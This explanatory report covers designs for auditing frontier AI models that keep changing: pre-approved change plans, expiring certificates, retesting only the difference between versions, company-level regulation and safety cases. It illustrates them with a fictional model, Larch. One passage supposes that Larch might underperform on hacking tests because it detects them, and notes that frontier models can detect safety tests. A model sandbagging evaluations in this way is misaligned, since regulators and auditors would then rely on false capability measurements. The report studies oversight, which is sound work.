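Anthropic could freeze its training tasks for a month because it had found a problem to fix. No developer is likely to stop changing its systems for every audit, so overseers need methods that allow for change. There are five main designs, and a regulator could combine several.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that contain AI, and makers often want to retrain the AI after the devices go on sale. A full review of every new version would be slow. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can submit a plan for future changes with the device. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: the intended changes, the method for developing and testing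 them, and an assessment of their effects.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, an update that follows the method and meets the preset criteria needs no new application. If an update fails the criteria, the maker should record the failure and leave the update out, under non-binding guidance described in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026). The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that changes the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as "substantial modifications", so they do not require a new assessment.

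In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged the FDA's plans the easiest innovation to transfer. Suppose a regulator had approved such a plan for the fictional model Larch in July, when Larch completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks. The limits in this table are invented.

| Update to Larch | What the plan allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
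| A filter patch that blocks a new attack | Any patch that still blocks all the attacks the old filter blocked | Passes without review |
| More training on office work, after which Larch completes 14 hacking tasks | Up to 15 tasks | Passes without review |
| The same training, after which Larch completes 20 | Up to 15 tasks | Developer records the failure and drops the update, or applies for a new review |
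| A web browser | No new tools | New review |
| A day of unattended work | Up to two hours | New review |
| A looser filter | No loosening | New review |

The developer would write the plan, run the tests and keep the results. The regulator would approve the plan, and an auditor could check a sample of the updates that passed.

The main weakness is that a capable model might game the limits. Larch, for example, might complete only 14 tasks because it detected the test. Rost notes that most of the devices the FDA has authorised are narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess, whereas frontier models can detect safety tests with close to 80% accuracy. Frontier companies also enforce their own safety frameworks, which Rost argues removes the outside check that makes the FDA's plans valuable. Even the FDA's oversight is weaker once a device is on sale, because the agency then relies heavily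 on makers to report problems. Rost alone rated the six arrangements, and offers the resulting patterns as hypotheses.

The tests also need a reliable grader. Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models, but the FDA's guidance sets no thresholds for validating these AI judges. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. In 13 of those studies, no human expert checked the judge.

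A plan can cover only the changes that somebody foresaw. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) deals with this by restricting what can change in AI agents that help banks make lending decisions. Only the software around the model may change, through a fixed set of edits and a fixed rule for accepting them, all of which a bank could write down beforehand. A frontier developer that keeps training the model itself could not specify its changes this way, so for frontier AI the design suits routine maintenance better than new abilities.

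### Findings that expire

An auditor can also attach conditions to a finding and withdraw the finding if those conditions no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate name the model version, the safety settings and how people can use the system, and state which changes would be material. After a material change, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower status until the auditor had completed a review. Organisations certified for information security already have to maintain their controls continuously, and aviation companies must apply to amend their certificates when certain changes mean they no longer meet the requirements.

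Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the system's settings. This fits the earlier model of expiry, in which a finding about decision procedures stays valid longer than one about a filter. The developer would have to warn the auditor of upcoming changes. An oversight body could publicly track each company's latest audit results so that customers would see when one had lapsed.

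The weak point is deciding which changes are material. Accountants can set a threshold in money, but Brundage and colleagues say AI has no agreed equivalent. One safety framework that Zhu collected aimed for evaluations every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. A model could become much more dangerous well before a sixfold increase. The EU's Code of Practice gives better examples of triggers but leaves the first judgement to the developer.

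Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, suggests a more systematic rule in which each finding comes with a list of the parts of the system it depends on. The effect of a change on a finding then depends on the size of the change and on how much the finding relies on the changed part.

| How much the finding relies on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critically** | Review | Retest | Invalid |
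| **Somewhat** | No effect | Review | Retest |
| **Slightly** | No effect | No effect | Review |

If a finding needs a review, a person must confirm that the evidence still holds. If it needs a retest, it can't be used for new decisions until someone repeats the test, but it can support an existing permission until a deadline. When Larch's developer loosened the filter, the finding that the filter stopped cyberattacks would have become invalid, but the finding that executives saw the test results before the July launch would have remained valid.

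Small changes can add up without triggering a retest. If each of 20 patches raised the share of attacks that get through by half a percentage point, the total increase would be 10 points, although no reviewer had seen a large change. Srivastava's rules do not model this, and the paper recommends that organisations set a limit on cumulative change. Nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions.

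### Testing only the difference

When a finding needs a retest, an auditor can save work by concentrating on what changed. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) offers a method for certifying that an update has not made a model worse by more than a chosen tolerance.

The auditor runs the old and new versions on the same requests. Wherever they give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so those cases cannot affect the difference in accuracy. If ρ is the share of requests on which the answers differ, and Δ is the change in the error rate, then:

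|Δ| ≤ ρ

Suppose the old and new versions of a system give different answers to 40 of 10,000 requests. Even if the old version was right and the new one wrong in all 40 cases, accuracy across the 10,000 requests has fallen by only 0.4 percentage points. If the auditor can accept a loss of one point, and the margin for sampling error is small enough, the auditor doesn't need to find out which answers were correct.

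If the versions differ more often, people check a sample of the disagreements. The number of answers they must check grows roughly in line with ρ²/ε², where ρ is the share of requests on which the versions differ and ε is the tolerance. If they didn't compare the versions first, the number would grow with ρ/ε². The comparison therefore reduces the number of checks by a factor of about 1/ρ, or roughly tenfold when the versions differ on a tenth of requests.

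Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the audits that could certify an update as harmless required no human checking. Where the versions differed on more than 1% of requests, the median audit required 327 checked answers, compared with 2,906 for ordinary sampling. The method also flagged the update in 651 of 660 trials in which it had reduced accuracy by at least two points, with no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

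One result suggests that updates should not be classified by type. Storing a model's numbers less precisely, a common way to make it cheaper to run, did almost no harm. Another efficiency change, which an engineer might also have assumed was safe, reduced accuracy by a median of 14 points.

The developer has to keep the old version available and let the auditor query both it and the new one. The guarantee holds only if the auditor chooses which disagreements between the two versions to check without knowing the correct answers. An AI judge can help choose, because a bad judge can waste effort but can't make the certificate false.

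The method's main weakness for safety is that it measures average performance, as the fairness audits did. Suppose the old Larch helped with an attack once in 10,000 requests and the new one does so once in 1,000. If the versions otherwise agree, they differ on about 0.1% of requests. The update would pass with a tolerance of one percentage point, even though the new version helps with attacks ten times as often. A stricter tolerance would help with random failures but would require more testing. Srivastava calculates that a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

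Balachandran's largest language model had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have, and performed classification tasks. The method doesn't cover open-ended conversation, where someone has to judge the quality of each reply. Small losses can also add up over repeated updates, since ten certified updates could each lose just under a point. Auditors should also compare each version with the one that first passed a full audit.

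### Overseeing the company

Even with efficient retests, overseers still have to keep up with each change to a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should focus mainly on the large companies that develop the models. A company might come under the rules once its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount, regardless of which models it was training. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

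A threshold based on the computing power used in training can quickly go out of date. As computing becomes cheaper, the threshold may start to cover ordinary models. A system's abilities also increasingly come from the software around its models and the computing power used to run them. Some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system, do not come from any one model. The United States already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their risky products change quickly.

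Under this design, a regulator would set duties for Larch's developer, such as controlling who can add a tool or making sure someone answers every security alarm. The developer would keep records, and auditors would test whether staff followed the procedures. Many of the auditors' findings could still hold after the September update.

Companies do change their rules. In one revision that Zhu records, a developer replaced a statement that it would not release a high-risk model externally with text allowing deployment once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. An auditor who visits once a year would need to hear about a change like that when it happens.

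A more serious objection is that a dangerous system can still pass sound procedures, which is also a problem for compliance audits. Larch's developer might run every required test and still miss a new kind of attack because none of the tests covers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow requirements about models within their company-wide rules. That seems necessary, because inspecting a company can show whether it would respond well to a warning but not whether its tests would produce one. A spending threshold could also miss a small company that built a dangerous system cheaply.

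### Making development wait

None of these designs prevents a developer from building systems faster than anyone can check them. One way to prevent this is to require a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

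*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes applying the idea before training. Companies would first have to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As the risks grew, they might have to submit a case covering the model's expected abilities, its security and the plans for testing it. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

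A case written before training depends on forecasts, so the developer of Larch's successor would have to update it at agreed points during training and continue only if the argument still held. The regulator or an auditor would need enough expertise to find gaps in the argument, and a persuasive case could still rest on a false assumption.

OpenAI's slowdown in August showed that a leading developer can briefly hold back a major training run, but no outside evaluator had the power to keep it on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the run as the company's largest planned use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

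To make the problem visible, Rosenbacke and colleagues would first have developers publish two figures for each new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance.

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 30 days, and its only review team takes 50 days to check each one. The reviews form a queue, and the team finishes checking the fifth model 130 days after it was ready. By then, the developer has built four more. A second team would clear the queue, but each review would still end after the next model was ready.

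Rosenbacke and colleagues treat no particular ratio as safe, because a review's length does not show how good it is. They worry more about "review debt", the unresolved questions that a developer carries from one generation into the next. They therefore propose that each developer also publish a rule for what it must finish before taking the next major step, such as reviewing every serious incident. Developers could manipulate the figures by starting the first clock late or narrowing the review, so an independent supervisor should eventually keep both clocks.

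A developer that waits alone may lose ground to its rivals, a concern raised in the debate over Anthropic's promise to pause. Countries face the same problem. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei believes that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down.

They reply that a developer can publish its figures and its rule without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. This first step is easy to take, but it does not make anyone wait. A binding pause would come later, through a contract or a law.

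A law that applied to every domestic developer would deal with more of the objection. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements and wrote that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone. National rules would still leave foreign rivals free to continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that rivals have checked each other before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let inspectors into each other's missile sites. Rost's analysis shows that AI would be harder to check, because inspectors cannot count a model's abilities as they count centrifuges. They might find it easier to verify that a large training run had stopped than to establish what a finished model could do.

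### One update from notice to decision

Larch's September update added a web browser, allowed a day of unattended work and loosened the filter. The following procedure shows how the designs could work together for such an update, though no existing law prescribes it. The time limits are illustrative, except the 20 working days for testing, which is the minimum the EU's Code suggests for most tests.

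| Step | Who acts | Working days | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classify** | The developer lists every change and the findings it affects | Before release or unattended internal use | The update cannot go ahead |
| **Dispute** | An embedded evaluator or the auditor can object | 3 | The developer's classification stands unless new evidence appears |
| **Settle the dispute** | The regulator | 2 | The update counts as material |
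| **Test** | An outside evaluator, which the regulator picks from a vetted list | 20, with one extension of 10 | The evaluator reports what it has finished |
| **Decide** | The regulator | 5 | The untested changes stay switched off |

Suppose the developer accepts that the browser is a material change but calls the looser filter a minor one. An embedded evaluator objects that the browser gives people new ways to exploit a weak filter, and the regulator agrees. The outside evaluator compares the July and September versions on the same requests, then spends most of its time on attacks that use the browser. It does not repeat the July review of how executives approve launches, because that process has not changed.

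After 30 days, the evaluator has finished testing the browser and the filter but not a full day of unattended work. It has found no serious problem so far. The regulator allows the browser and the filter but keeps Larch's old two-hour limit on unattended work. If the developer had caused the delay by withholding access, the 30-day period would pause until it granted access. An urgent repair that only tightened a safeguard could take effect immediately and be tested afterwards.

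The default matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Because the regulator's silence blocks an update here, an understaffed office could hold up a safe one, but treating silence as approval could let dangerous updates go ahead unexamined. Allowing the tested parts to go ahead reduces the delay but does not remove it. The full procedure could take 40 working days (eight weeks), slightly longer than the leading model typically keeps its lead. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to call their updates minor, and the evaluators who can dispute that would need to see every update, including those the developer says are too small to review.
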